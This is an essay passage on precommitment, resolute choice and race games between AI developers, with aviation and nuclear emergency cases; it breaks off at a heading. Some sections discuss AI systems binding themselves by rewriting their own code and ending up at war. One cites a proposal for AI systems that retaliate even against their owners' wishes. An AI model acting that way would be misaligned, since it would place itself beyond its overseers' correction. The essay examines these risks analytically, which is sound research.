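Strotz's advice to settle for a plan one will follow, if binding isn't possible, is now usually called *sophisticated choice*. In the discounting example, the chief executive knows in April that she will abandon a six-week pause. She could prevent this by paying an auditor to hold a restart key. If that costs 2 in April terms, the pause is worth 14.7 to her instead of 16.7. Or she could plan a two-week investigation that brings a benefit of 85. On Sunday, this would be worth 63.75 to her, just above the 60 from an immediate restart, so she would go through with it. In April,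 the investigation is worth 15.9 to her, compared with 14.7 for the pause with an auditor and 12 for a restart, so a sophisticated chief executive chooses the investigation.

Edward McClennen thought she could do better still. A *resolute* chooser adopts the best plan and then carries it out because she adopted it, without paying for a device. She would complete the six-week pause and get the full 16.7. *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (McClennen 1993) argues that the standard theory of rational choice treats a rule as only a maxim, so people who follow the theory have to settle for a second-best outcome.

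On Sunday she would rather restart, so she needs a reason to keep the resolution. According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen argued that the later self has an incentive to keep the earlier self's resolution when resolute choice produces the best outcome for the person as a whole. This argument is most convincing for someone who faces many such choices, since she saves the cost of a device each time. It is less convincing for a single crisis, because on Sunday, by her own reckoning at that moment, keeping the resolution leaves her 10 worse off.

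Gauthier's defence starts with two farmers who would each do better if they helped each other harvest. The first farmer's crops will be ready next week, and his neighbour's a week later. The first farmer is about to retire to Florida, so once he has received help, he has nothing to gain by returning it. His neighbour realises this and refuses to help, so both harvest alone. Both would be better off if the first farmer were the kind of person who returns help because he has sincerely said he would.

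Gauthier concluded that we should judge a way of making decisions by all its effects, including the opportunities it opens up. A person who at each moment does whatever is best from then on loses opportunities that depend on trust. It can therefore be rational to take an action that isn't the best one available at the time.

Gauthier's test for keeping a commitment was whether doing so would leave a person better off than if she had never made it. According to MacIntosh (2022), Gauthier held that it is never rational to act on an intention that fails this test. Suppose the company won a contract worth 30 by promising to halt after an escape. If halting costs 20, the company is still 10 ahead and should keep its promise. If halting turns out to cost 50, the promise was a mistake and the company may break it. By the same test, carrying out a one-off threat after it has failed is normally irrational,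 because the person would have been better off not making the threat.

### The toxin puzzle

The best-known objection to resolute choice is a thought experiment by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. In *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983), a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention at midnight, and if you pass, the money will be in your account by morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

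Most people would gladly be ill for a day for a million dollars. But by the afternoon you will already have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You know this at midnight, so it is hard to see how you can intend to drink. Your son, a Pentagon strategist, suggests binding yourself, perhaps by hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink. Your daughter, a lawyer, points out that the contract forbids such outside incentives, as well as tricks such as hypnosis.

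Kavka concluded that our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, just as our evidence limits what we can believe. If he is right, resoluteness takes more than willpower, because the chief executive can't sincerely intend in April to do something on Sunday if she already knows that she will then have no good reason to do it.

Gauthier replied that drinking the toxin is rational. If the billionaire allowed it, you would willingly spend the night strapped to a couch with a tube in your mouth that would deliver the toxin in the morning, so it would be better to decide to drink it and sleep in your own bed. He thought it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". A person who accepts his view passes the scanner and gains a million dollars. A person who accepts Kavka's view misses out on the money, and so fails by the same standard that makes her refuse to drink.

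Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, accepted that a disposition can be useful and that acquiring it can be rational, but denied that this makes acting on it rational. He imagined a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational. But under its influence he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and it is hard to believe that this is rational too.

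Another of his examples bears on Gauthier's test. You are on a desert island with someone who makes threats, and you have trained yourself to ignore them. That habit once saved your life. Now the other person threatens to blow you both up unless you hand over a coconut, and rescuers have just landed on the beach. Ignoring the threat leaves you better off than if you had never acquired the habit, because without it you would have died earlier. So by Gauthier's test, you should keep the coconut, even though you will die. Similarly, a plan that saved the company last year could pass the test even if following it this year would ruin the company.

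Parfit conceded that Gauthier's view has some appeal for promises. Gauthier can also fairly ask why anyone should accept a theory of rationality that predictably leaves its followers worse off. Parfit answered that a belief can be useful without being true.

Philosophers still disagree about whether it is rational to drink the toxin, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007). They agree more widely about Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who wears a device that applies an electric current to his body. Each week he can turn it up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently turn it down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so he always has a reason to go up one more, until he is in agony. Philosophers widely agree that he should stop at some point, even though he would prefer one more step. A chief executive who tells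 herself that one more day of training adds almost no risk is in a similar position.

However, this doesn't prove that people need to be resolute. The philosophers Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman argue that the self-torturer has to stop in good time, but not necessarily at a point he chose in advance.

The toxin puzzle is also less like the Friday case, because drinking the toxin achieves nothing, while keeping the model off gives the investigators six weeks to find the fault. On Sunday, the chief executive still has a reason to wait, even if she gives it too little weight. The puzzle is more like the flood plain case. Once the houses are there, refusing to build levees does no good, and the only benefit would have come from people believing in advance that the government would refuse.

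### If resolute choice fails

Even if Kavka and Parfit are right that a rational person can't carry out a plan just because she adopted it, the company in the worked example would still save 24 per crisis. Its leaders have only an hour to think, and following the 90% rule is their best option at that moment, so they don't have to act against their own judgement. The tracing software also keeps all its value, because the chief executive will want to use it on Friday whether or not she feels bound by her decision in April.

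She would have to give up more to deal with temptation. She would have to pay for the auditor's key or settle for the two-week investigation, which in the example leaves her 0.8 worse off in April terms than a resolute person. Companies can also use contracts and penalties, which Kavka had to rule out to make his puzzle work.

Plans that work by changing other people's expectations would be weakened most. If a plan helps only because others believe the decision-maker will do something she will later have no reason to do, she needs a commitment that will still bind her when the time comes, which can be hard to find. For example, a government can ban levees on a flood plain, but once enough families live there, it will have good reasons to repeal the ban.

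## How do rivals in a race change the case for commitment?

Families on a flood plain only try to predict what the government will do. A rival developer can also test a company's commitment, exploit it, or commit first. Whether a company gains by committing therefore depends on what its rival will want to do next.

### Leaving the choice to the other side

If a driver speeds up until he can't stop, and the driver coming the other way realises it, the second driver has to give way. Schelling said that this kind of commitment leaves the other person with the "last clear chance" to avoid a crash. The house buyer who bets against himself puts the seller in the same position, because he has, in Schelling's words, "voluntarily, conspicuously, and irreversibly changed" his own incentives.

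For this to work, the opponent has to see the commitment and believe it, and it has to be hard to undo. A driver who speeds up in thick fog has committed himself, but the other driver can't see it. If he only shouts that his brakes have failed, the other driver may not believe him. And if he can still stop, he may lose his nerve.

Schelling added that a threat should leave as little room for judgement as possible. Once it has failed to deter, both sides would rather forget it and will use any vagueness to do so. He therefore recommended tying threats to visible acts, even somewhat arbitrary ones, such as carrying a weapon rather than intending to use it. The company's rule about its test network leaves less room for judgement than a pledge to act if a model "proves dangerous".

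The speeding driver wins because the other driver's best reply is to give way. A company that wants both sides of a race to slow down has a harder problem, because it needs its rival to trust a promise. Schelling pointed out that corporations have a legal "right" to be sued. This right helps them borrow money, because lenders would have little reason to trust a promise to repay from a firm that nobody could sue.

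### A game for two developers

Suppose a company and a rival developer each choose whether to slow down or rush. The table shows their payoffs for each outcome, with the company's first.

| | Rival slows down | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Company rushes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival slows down, the company gets 4 by rushing and 3 by slowing down. If the rival rushes, the company gets 1 by rushing and 0 by slowing down. So the company should rush either way, and so should its rival. They end up with 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

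An unconditional promise to slow down leaves the company worse off. Even if the rival sees the promise, believes it and knows it is irreversible, the rival does best by rushing, which gets it 4 and leaves the company with 0. The promise meets all of Schelling's conditions but fails because it removes the rival's fear of losing without giving it a reason to slow down.

A conditional pledge gives a developer a reason to slow down. If each developer promises to slow down only while the other does, and each can see at once what the other is doing, a developer gets 1 by rushing and 3 by slowing down. Real developers can't see each other so clearly. Let *d* be the probability that a developer catches a cheating rival early enough to start rushing too, in which case both get 1. A cheat who isn't caught in time gets 4. Cheating on an honest rival is then worth 4(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 4 − 3*d*, on average,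 which is less than the 3 from slowing down only if *d* is more than one third.

The required detection rate rises above one third if the prize for rushing alone is larger. If a lone rusher gets 10 instead of 4, the developers need to catch more than 78% of cheating, and if it gets 100, more than 98%. False alarms also raise the requirement. If there is a 20% chance that a mistaken accusation will set off a race between two honest developers, keeping the pledge is worth only 2.6, and the required detection rate in the original game rises from 33% to 47%.

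The words "in time" matter most for crisis planning. In the Friday case, the chief executive could phone her rival and propose that both companies halt. But if it takes a month to discover a secret training run, and the lead is three weeks, *d* is close to zero. To verify a halt, the companies would need an agreed definition of one, inspectors with access to both sets of data centres, and some way to measure what the computers are doing. They can't arrange these in fifty hours, so they have to set up verification before the crisis.

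Even good verification doesn't guarantee success. Suppose *d* is 50%. Keeping the pledge is worth 3 if the rival keeps its own and 0.5 if the rival cheats. Cheating is worth 2.5 if the rival keeps its pledge and 1 if the rival cheats too. The chief executive should then keep her pledge only if she thinks the rival is more likely than not to keep its own. If *d* is 90%, a 6% chance that the rival will keep its pledge is enough.

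Conditional pledges thus turn the prisoner's dilemma into a *stag hunt*, a game that can end with both sides cooperating or neither, depending on what each expects the other to do. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, describes a similar game on an island where people are used to treating each other aggressively. Each islander gets 20 and would get 50 if everyone were friendly, but anyone who is friendly alone gets nothing. Myerson argues that such expectations change only when a leader whom people accept draws their attention to the better outcome.

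Schelling suggested building trust in small steps. If two people each promise to give a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does, both may be tempted to cheat. If they take turns giving small amounts, neither risks more than one instalment. Two developers could similarly begin by exchanging safety test results, then allow short inspections, and only later agree to halt training together. This works less well if most of the prize comes with the final step, because a developer could cooperate until then and cheat.

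The analysis also depends on the order of the payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that the payoffs would form a prisoner's dilemma if supporters of racing were right about them, but disputes their view, partly because racing increases various risks. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do all the intellectual work humans can.) If those risks reduced a lone rusher's payoff from 4 to 2, each developer would want to slow down as long as it expected the other to, so they would need reassurance more than enforcement.

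### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams give up to win. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, the chance of disaster is 20%.

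A team's own success is worth 1 to it and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues calculated the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. They did this for teams that know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. The table applies their formulas to a race in which *µ* is 2.

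| Chance of disaster | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity make this race more dangerous, as one would expect. More surprisingly, so does knowing more about the teams' capabilities. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risk of choosing low safety. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team. At an enmity of 1, a leader ahead by 1 or more can be completely safe, but one ahead by 0.1 chooses a safety level of only 0.1. A team that doesn't know how close the race is has no such reason to lower its safety.

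If enmity is low and safety matters more than capability in deciding who wins, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. Teams are still safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own.

This need not conflict with verification. A conditional pledge requires developers to know whether their rivals are keeping it, while the danger in this model comes from knowing how far ahead or behind they are. An inspector could confirm that both companies have halted without telling either one how good the other's models are. In practice, it would be hard to keep these kinds of information separate, since anyone who inspects a training run learns something about the model. Armstrong and colleagues also warned that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

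Their model leaves out pledges, although they suggested that agreements could help teams escape a dangerous equilibrium. Teams choose only once, so they cannot react to a rival's choice. The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down, which would be wrong if a safer system were easier to develop further.

### Voluntary pledges with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) did include pledges. In its model, two developers race through about 100 rounds of work towards a large prize. Working safely costs money and takes longer, but working unsafely risks a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains. Developers meet in pairs within a population of 100 and tend to copy whoever is doing better.

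The right policy depends on the risk. If unsafe work is 50% faster, everyone is better off taking the risk when the chance of disaster is below 33%. Above 78%, developers choose safety without encouragement. Between those figures, safety would be better for the group, but unsafe work spreads because it benefits the individual developer. Punishing all unsafe work helps in this middle range but suppresses useful innovation when the risk is low. Early in a technology's development, the regulator may not know which range applies.

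In Han and colleagues' model, developers could choose whether to pledge safety to each other, and only those who broke a pledge could be punished. At low risk, the most successful strategy was to refuse to pledge and work fast. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, the most successful strategy was to pledge, work safely with anyone who also pledged, and punish cheats by slowing them down. Developers who followed this strategy worked unsafely with anyone who refused to pledge, so refusers couldn't exploit them. At higher risks, most developers worked safely without a pledge.

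The punishment had to slow the cheat more than the punisher. When it slowed both equally, some developers survived by pledging safety and breaking their word. Penalties from an outside institution gave results similar to penalties from the other developer.

The pledges in this model resemble those in the two-developer game, but the developers have advantages that real ones may lack. They always find out when a partner has cheated. They also learn by copying others over many races, but a race to build the first AGI might happen only once. The model also places the risk only on the developer who works unsafely, as *To regulate or not* (2019) states about the original version. If a disaster also harmed careful developers and the public, safety would be more valuable to the group, but an unsafe developer would have no more reason to choose it.

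### Racing towards a shared catastrophe

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that no danger is large enough to make everyone careful if the catastrophe would hit the winner and the loser equally.

Suppose launching an AGI costs 10, the AGI has a 50% chance of being safe, and each side would lose 100 in a catastrophe. A safe AGI is worth 60 to whoever launches first and nothing to the other side. A company that launches first can expect 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 100 − 10 = −30. If its rival launches first, the company can expect −50, because it gains nothing from a safe AGI and still faces a 50% chance of catastrophe. So the company launches, even though it expects a loss from launching.

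If the loss from a catastrophe were 1,000 instead, the two figures would be −480 and −500, and launching would still be better by 20. The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both figures, so it cancels out.

In this example, launching first beats coming second whenever the prize is above 20, but launching is worthwhile in itself only when the prize is above 120. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". It widens as the harm from a catastrophe increases. If that harm were 1,000, the region would stretch from 20 to 1,020.

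Good intentions can make the problem worse, because a developer that greatly fears a catastrophe and trusts itself more than its rivals has an especially strong reason to hurry. Suppose the company believes that its own AGI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%. Its advantage from launching first then rises by 10 if a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, and by 100 if it would mean a loss of 1,000.

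However, the calculation compares launching first only with letting the rival launch. If neither side launched, both would get 0, which is better than −30. So throughout the suicide region, a company confident that its rival would hold back would want to hold back too. Tan assumes the rival won't hold back, because he is describing a race already under way. He contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which players choose whether to cooperate before the race starts. There, cooperation can be stable if the harm from a misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of being first. This contrast is a reason to agree on restraint early.

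Tan considers three remedies:

- **Sharing the prize.** In the example, promising the loser about 45% of the prize would be enough to stop a premature launch. If a catastrophe would cost 1,000, the share would have to be almost half.
- **A deposit.** A developer would lose this if it launched without an independent safety certificate. To remove the suicide region completely, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of a catastrophe to one side. Nobody could pay that for a global disaster, though Tan thinks smaller deposits would help.
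- **Verification.** If both sides can see that a launch is a long way off, they can afford to be careful. But a developer that sees its rival about to win might rush out an unsafe system, so Tan recommends combining verification with a shared prize.

The last point shows a weakness in the two-developer game, which treats the payoffs as fixed. If the payoff to a developer who rushes alone rises as the finish gets closer, a detection rate that was high enough early in the race may later be too low.

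Tan's model also has limitations. The two sides are identical in the basic version and suffer equally in a catastrophe, and the rate at which they learn to make AI safe is fixed. Tan says adding more players wouldn't change the main result. A more serious limitation is that the winner gets almost the entire prize. If second place were worth nearly as much as first, the two sides would have little reason to rush.

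### Deals before anyone knows who will win

The chief executive's uncertainty about her lead makes Friday's decision harder, but it could have helped her reach an agreement in April. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) compares such agreements to insurance, which homeowners can buy only before lightning strikes the house.

In its main example, the United States and China each have a 50% chance of winning a decisive advantage from advanced AI. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. They could instead agree to take 5,000 each. If both value every tenfold increase equally, so that going from 10 to 100 units is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000, the gamble is worth the same to each as a guaranteed 100 units, which is one-fiftieth of what the deal offers.

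The gains from agreeing to share shrink as a winner emerges. By the same reasoning, a country with a 90% chance of winning would accept any share above about 3,980 units, so it would still accept an equal split. At 95% it would demand at least 6,310, at 99% about 9,120, and once it had won it would have no reason to share.

These gains depend on how much the two sides dislike risk. If a country valued every unit equally, a 50% chance of 10,000 units would be worth about 5,000 to it, so an equal split would gain it almost nothing. Company leaders who care only about coming first might turn down a deal that a cautious government would welcome.

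The deal also has to survive one side realising that it could take everything. Forethought suggests that the two countries could grow at the same pace and retaliate against small breaches, as long as no single breach could be decisive. They could also build a joint enforcement body, or give the power to retaliate to AI systems that would use it even if their owners no longer wanted to. Forethought is unsure that any of this would work, though more hopeful than not. Each side would struggle to verify that the other's enforcement system does what its owner claims.

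People may also agree to things they don't understand. In the 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth, and most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little. Forethought therefore proposes limits on early deals, such as expiry dates, caps on how much anyone can commit, and clauses that cancel a deal if it is later found to have been badly judged when it was made. However, an expiry date might lead both sides to race to be in a stronger position when they renegotiate.

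### Committing too soon

Chicken is a game in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws his steering wheel out of the window where the other can see it, the other has to swerve. Each therefore wants to throw out the wheel first, but if both do it at once, they crash.

*The Commitment Races problem*, an online essay, generalises this into a warning about advanced AI. An agent that cares only about consequences will give in to commitments others have already made, so it has a reason to make its own first. Such agents would do better as a group if they learned more about each other before committing, but each one gains by committing early, when it knows the least about the others.

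In the essay's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share. One defines fairness by the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. They meet years later and end up at war.

This can happen even when the rules differ only slightly. Suppose that if A gets a fraction *x* of its best possible outcome, B can get at most 1 − *x*² of its own. Under the Nash solution, A gets 0.58 and B gets 0.67, while under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution each gets 0.62. If A has committed to accepting no less than 0.62, and B no less than 0.67, they can't make a deal, even though each demand follows from a respectable theory of fairness.

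Schelling had seen the danger in 1956, when he imagined bargaining by post in a society where a signed offer is absolutely binding. If a buyer and a seller sign incompatible offers before receiving each other's letters, they can't trade. But he added that people who foresee such a clash will be more reluctant to commit. When a threat has failed to deter, both sides have an interest in undoing it, though they may not agree on how to do it.

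A formal model by Dutta (2024) supports a more hopeful view. It builds on Schelling's theory and lets bargainers back down, but with a penalty. They either make compatible demands and agree at once, or make incompatible demands and back down after a delay. As the penalty grows, the equilibria that the bargainers would have no shared reason to renegotiate converge on a single efficient outcome, which neither side could improve on without hurting the other. But in an equilibrium, bargainers correctly anticipate each other's strategies, which the essay's two AI systems didn't do.

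*The Commitment Races problem* answers several other objections. One is that an intelligent system would see the disaster coming. The essay replies that the pressure to move first could make the system commit before it is wise enough to foresee the disaster. Another is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats today. The essay answers that an AI could bind itself much more firmly than a person can, by changing its own code. A third is that a system foolish enough to rush into commitments would be too foolish to be dangerous. The essay expresses hope that this is true but advises against relying on it. It also expresses uncertainty about how big the problem is.

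The arguments for early and late commitment apply to different things. Forethought describes agreements that both sides have read and accepted, while the essay is mainly about demands that each side fixes without knowing the other's. A company can therefore start early on negotiating a conditional pledge and building ways to verify it, while putting off any irreversible threat. But even conditional pledges can clash. If one developer takes "slowing down" to mean using fewer computers and the other takes it to mean releasing fewer products, each could honestly accuse the other of cheating.

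### Promising not to use a victory

A country that is falling behind can also attack before its rival wins. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could reduce the risk of such a preventive war by convincing its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The argument depends on adversaries fearing that AI could give the United States that much power, but not on whether it actually could.

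This promise is hard to make credible. The United States would make it now but have to keep it after becoming far stronger, when it would gain more from breaking the promise and other countries would be less able to punish it. A later government might also have different intentions from the present one.

Public promises meet the first of Schelling's conditions because they are easy to see, but they are weak on the other two. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit.

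Spending a lot of money to show good faith doesn't help much either. Suppose avoiding a war is worth 5 to a peaceful United States, and 55 to an aggressive one that plans to dominate its rivals later. A peaceful government might pay 4 to reassure its adversaries, but an aggressive one would pay the same, so the adversaries can't tell from the payment which kind of government they face. Patell and Guest are somewhat more hopeful about assets held in escrow, which the United States would get back only if it kept its word. But the assets might have to be enormous to outweigh the gains from domination.

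The strongest commitment would make the threatening action impossible. The United States could build AI systems that lack certain military abilities, or that refuse to use them against other countries' sovereignty. Patell and Guest call this a *foreclosure guarantee* and link it to Schelling's idea that people can gain power by binding themselves. If it worked, it would be very hard to undo, but adversaries would struggle to verify it. They would have to check that the AI systems they know about have these limits and that there are no secret systems.

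The technology for such checks is at an early stage, and Patell and Guest cite an estimate that one approach, building limits into the computer hardware, could take "several years" to develop. Developers also can't yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably. Even a system that always refused to design weapons might make scientific discoveries that someone else could turn into weapons, or help build a successor without the same limits.

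None of these measures fully meets Schelling's conditions, but restraint might not have to be completely credible to prevent a war. Suppose an adversary thinks there is a 50% chance that AI could give a country overwhelming power, a 50% chance that the United States would get there first, and a 40% chance that it would then use that power against the adversary. Multiplied together, these put the overall danger at 10%. If the adversary would go to war only over a danger above 8%, the United States could prevent the war by convincing it that the last chance is 30% rather than 40%, which lowers the overall danger to 7.5%. Several imperfect measures together might achieve that, if the United States puts them in place before the adversary has to decide whether to attack.

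## Do decisions made in advance help pilots, reactor operators and surgical teams?

Pilots, reactor operators and surgical teams often have to act within minutes, but no rival is trying to exploit their plans. Many of their emergencies happen often enough, in reality or in simulators, for researchers to count the mistakes. Their experience is therefore better evidence than invented numbers of whether people act better in a crisis when they have made some decisions in advance.

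### Stopping or taking off

An airliner on its takeoff run gains about 3 to 6 knots every second. If an engine fails early in the run, the crew should brake, but if it fails late, they no longer have enough runway to stop and should take off on the remaining power. The changeover comes at a decision speed called *V1*, which the crew works out before every flight. *Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?* (van Es, 2010) describes V1 as both the highest speed from which the aircraft can stop in the distance available and the lowest from which it can safely continue after an engine failure.

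A simplified calculation shows where the upper limit comes from. Suppose an aircraft accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and brakes at 3, and its crew takes two seconds to react, during which its speed stays constant. If the engine fails at a speed of *v* metres per second, the aircraft has used *v*²/4 metres of runway. It uses another 2*v* while the crew reacts and *v*²/6 while it brakes. On a 2,500-metre runway, these distances add up to the full length when *v* is about 75, or 146 knots. If rain reduces the braking to 2 metres per second squared, the limit falls to 134 knots.

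The crew also has to check that the aircraft could lose an engine at V1 and still get into the air before the runway ends. If no speed meets both conditions, the aircraft is too heavy for that runway and the crew has to leave some cargo, fuel or passengers behind. The calculation therefore tells pilots which option to choose and also stops them from starting a takeoff in which an engine failure could leave them with no safe option.

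The limit leaves little time for hesitation. If the crew in the example begins the stop two seconds late on the dry runway, the aircraft will be going 4 metres per second faster and will need 2,765 metres. It will leave the end of the runway at about 145 kilometres an hour.

Airlines divide the takeoff run into three stages. Up to about 80 or 100 knots, the crew stops for any fault. From there to V1, they stop only for an engine failure or something that affects their control of the aircraft. After V1, they continue unless the aircraft is unsafe to fly. Most modern airliners also hold back minor warnings from about 80 knots until the aircraft has climbed to 1,500 feet, because such warnings might lead pilots to do the wrong thing. Many airlines let only the captain call off a takeoff, so the two pilots don't have to settle who decides.

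### What pilots do after V1

Crews rarely abandon a takeoff, and they seldom come to harm when they do. A training guide from the US aviation regulator covered about 430 million takeoffs between 1958 and 2003. Crews abandoned 143,000 of them, and 97 of those ended in accidents or incidents, according to the aviation news outlet AIN (2015). Van Es estimates that a long-haul pilot might abandon a takeoff once in 25 years. Crews make almost 90% of these decisions below 100 knots, so few pilots have had to stop at high speed outside a simulator.

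Van Es examined 135 accidents and serious incidents from 1980 to 2008 in which the crew began to abort the takeoff after V1. In 90% of them, the aircraft could not stop on the runway. With hindsight, he judged that the crew should have continued the takeoff in 51% of the cases before 1994 and in 44% of the later ones, after the industry issued its training guide. The rate of these events fell by about 25% between the two periods, but better engines, tyres and maintenance may be part of the reason.

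The sample leaves out every crew that continued after V1 and landed safely, and any that stopped late without trouble, so these percentages don't measure how often pilots break the rule. The sample is more useful for showing where the rule is hard to apply. In the later period, 82% of the late stops were unrelated to an engine. When an engine fails, pilots can compare their instruments with a speed they already know. But after a loud bang or violent shaking, they have to judge whether the aircraft is "unsafe to fly", and they have had little guidance on how to tell.

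In 1993, the captain of a Boeing 747 at Frankfurt saw two buzzards over the runway and heard a loud bang just before lift-off. He thought the birds had damaged two engines, which could have justified stopping, but a bird had entered only one. He abandoned the takeoff after passing V1 and had to steer the aircraft off the runway onto soft ground.

The exception for an unsafe aircraft is an escape clause, but airlines can't just delete it. OPSGROUP's *Rejected take-offs aren't new* cites a 2017 MD-83 airliner accident in which stopping after V1 was right. A jammed control surface on the tail prevented the aircraft from lifting its nose. The crew abandoned the take-off and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway, but everyone on board survived. Under a rule with no exceptions, the crew would have had to keep accelerating in an aircraft that could not fly.

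Even pilots who make the right decision may carry it out too late. In 11% of the later cases, the crew decided before V1 to stop but began stopping after it. Van Es also describes a simulator experiment in which experienced airline pilots reacted faster as the aircraft gained speed, but more slowly again as it approached V1. Although they had decided in advance, they still needed time to recognise that the rule applied.

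### A checklist for the wrong height

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of Canada geese shortly after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York. It lost almost all thrust in both engines at about 3,000 feet. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the Airbus A320 on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people on board survived. The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) describes the crew's decisions in detail.

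The crew had a checklist for the failure of both engines. First Officer Jeffrey Skiles had just finished his training on the aircraft and found the right page quickly. But Airbus had written the checklist for failures above 20,000 feet, where its aircraft spend most of their time, and had not considered writing one for low altitude. The checklist was three pages long. Its first part covered restarting the engines and included two 30-second waits, while the guidance on landing in water came in the third part.

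The crew completed about a third of the list and never reached the landing guidance. Skiles spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart the engines because nothing in the cockpit could show him that they were too badly damaged to recover. Airbus had lengthened the list in 2005 by adding the water-landing steps, because crews had found it hard to jump between separate checklists in an emergency.

Sullenberger immediately started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that supplies electricity, although the checklist put this step much later. The NTSB concluded that starting it early improved the outcome because it kept the electrical power on and preserved the automatic protection against a stall.

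The two pilots had settled in training who would fly and who would read the checklist, so they did not have to improvise their roles. Skiles had the list out before Sullenberger asked for it, and both credited their training in teamwork. Sullenberger flew too slowly for most of the descent, believing he was holding the recommended gliding speed, so the aircraft hit the water hard and suffered more damage. The unread pages of the checklist might have helped to prevent this mistake.

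Pilots later tested in a simulator whether the aircraft could have reached an airport. They landed successfully in 8 of 15 attempts when they turned back immediately. The only attempt that allowed 35 seconds to recognise the problem and decide what to do fell short of the runway. One attempt isn't conclusive, but it supports Sullenberger's decision not to turn back. He had reasoned that if he turned back and was too low, he would have no other option left.

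US Airways had trained its pilots for a double engine failure at 25,000 feet. In every exercise at least one engine restarted, so the pilots had never practised what to do if neither did. The NTSB recommended training and a checklist for low-altitude failures, and "gates" in emergency checklists. A gate is an if-then instruction that sends the crew to another part of the list, for example to step 27 if the aircraft is below 3,000 feet. With a gate at the top, crews could use the same long checklist whether they had half an hour or three minutes.

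When a fire broke out on Swissair Flight 111 in 1998, the crew's smoke checklist would have taken 20 to 30 minutes to complete. The aircraft crashed about 20 minutes after the crew noticed the smoke.

### A gauge that rose while the water ran out

The crew of Flight 1549 knew they had lost their engines, but on 28 March 1979 the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania didn't know what had gone wrong. They made it worse by following a rule from their training.

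The reactor's cooling water was hotter than 500 degrees Fahrenheit, and high pressure kept it from boiling. An attached tank, the pressurizer, held both water and steam, which kept the pressure steady. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *An extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979) explains that operators had learned to watch the water level in this tank, because a high level normally meant that the reactor had enough water. They had also learned never to let the tank fill completely, or "go solid", because without the cushion of steam they would struggle to control the pressure.

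That morning, a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer stuck open. As steam and water escaped, the pressure fell and water in the reactor began to boil. The steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level there rose even though the system was losing water. A light on the control panel showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, but it made the valve appear to have closed.

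At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and emergency pumps came on automatically. The operators saw a high water level, feared that the system was filling completely with water, and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, the system lost about 32,000 gallons, more than a third of its capacity, according to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open.

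The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island accepted that the operators had made this mistake but did not regard it as the fundamental cause. Relief valves had already stuck open nine times at plants by the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, which had not told its customers. After a similar incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, one of the manufacturer's senior engineers asked for clearer instructions to operators. The commission found that if anyone had acted on his warning, which came 13 months before the accident, they could have prevented it.

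### Responding without a diagnosis

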